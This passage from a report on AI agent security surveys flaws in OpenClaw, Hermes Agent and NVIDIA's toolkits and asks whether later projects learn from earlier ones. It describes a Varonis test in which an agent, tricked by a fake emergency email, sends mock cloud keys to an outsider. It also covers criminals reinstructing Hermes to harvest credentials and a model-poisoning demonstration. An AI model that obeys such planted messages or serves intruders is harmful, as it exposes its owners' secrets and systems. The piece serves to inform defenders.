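Attacks on personal agents are even less likely to appear there. A person whose home computer leaks a password may never find out how it happened. Some attacks don't involve a coding flaw. In a test by the security company Varonis, summarised by tl;dr sec, an OpenClaw agent received an email about a fake emergency and forwarded mock cloud keys and database passwords to an outside address. A real owner could lose the same things this way, and the CVE records would still be accurate and complete.

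### Criminals who install Hermes Agent

Some reported attacks have also used Hermes Agent without exploiting any flaw in it. The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) describes a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that enters machines whose Docker service is open to the internet without a password. It then installs an ordinary copy of Hermes and gives it new instructions to obey the criminals and collect credentials.

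The victims had not chosen to install Hermes, so no Hermes update could have protected them, and safer defaults would not have helped because the attackers chose the settings. The victims could have protected themselves by closing or securing Docker. In July, other attackers ran Hermes unattended against Thailand's finance ministry. These cases show that a capable agent is useful to criminals, but they don't show that Hermes is unsafe for people who install it themselves.

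They do show a limit of the restriction view. A company can keep agents away from its employees' mailboxes, but criminals can still download a free agent and use it on computers they have broken into.

### Whether later projects learn

Some developers have learned from other projects, or at least several have reached the same conclusions. Hermes had rules for reporting security problems privately early on, and NanoClaw runs agents in containers by default. But defaults have not become steadily stricter. AutoGPT asked users for approval in 2023, while Langflow logged visitors in automatically until October 2026, and OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default when version 2.0 came out.

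Missing or faulty login checks have been especially persistent. In October, nine months after OpenClaw's exposed gateways made news, stack.watch's *Hermes Agent Nousresearch Hermes Agent* recorded a way to bypass authentication in the part of Hermes that receives messages from other services. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのAIエージェント開発支援ツールに深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that on 27 October NVIDIA disclosed missing authentication in its NeMo Agent Toolkit. The flaw had the maximum severity of 10 and could let an attacker run code. Version 1.9.0 fixes it.

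NVIDIA's engineers had been helping to secure OpenClaw, so the company had ample opportunity to learn about this kind of mistake. Yet its NemoClaw package, meant to make OpenClaw safer, needed a fix for a high-severity flaw in August. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers had used the flaw to reach a program that runs models locally and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour.

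Lessons can fail to spread even within a project. In April, OpenClaw's developers replaced their denylist of protected gateway settings with an allowlist. vuln.today shows that their Windows companion program still relied on an incomplete denylist for a different kind of setting until version 2026.7.1. The same program asked for consent before recording the screen but not before taking a screenshot.

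September's records include similar flaws in OpenClaw and Hermes. Both could run an attacker's code after the user opened an untrusted folder, because software they relied on applied settings stored in that folder. Developers have fixed both flaws. An advisory usually describes one product's mistake and gives the version its users should install, so developers of other products have to recognise the general problem and search their own code for it. Few are likely to do this for every advisory when they are under pressure to release new features.

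Shared code spreads repairs more reliably. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA's September additions to its list of exploited flaws included one in Starlette, a toolkit that many Python web services use, and one in LiteLLM, which connects programs to different AI models. Because many projects can depend on the same toolkit, one flaw can affect them all, and one repair can protect them as soon as they update.
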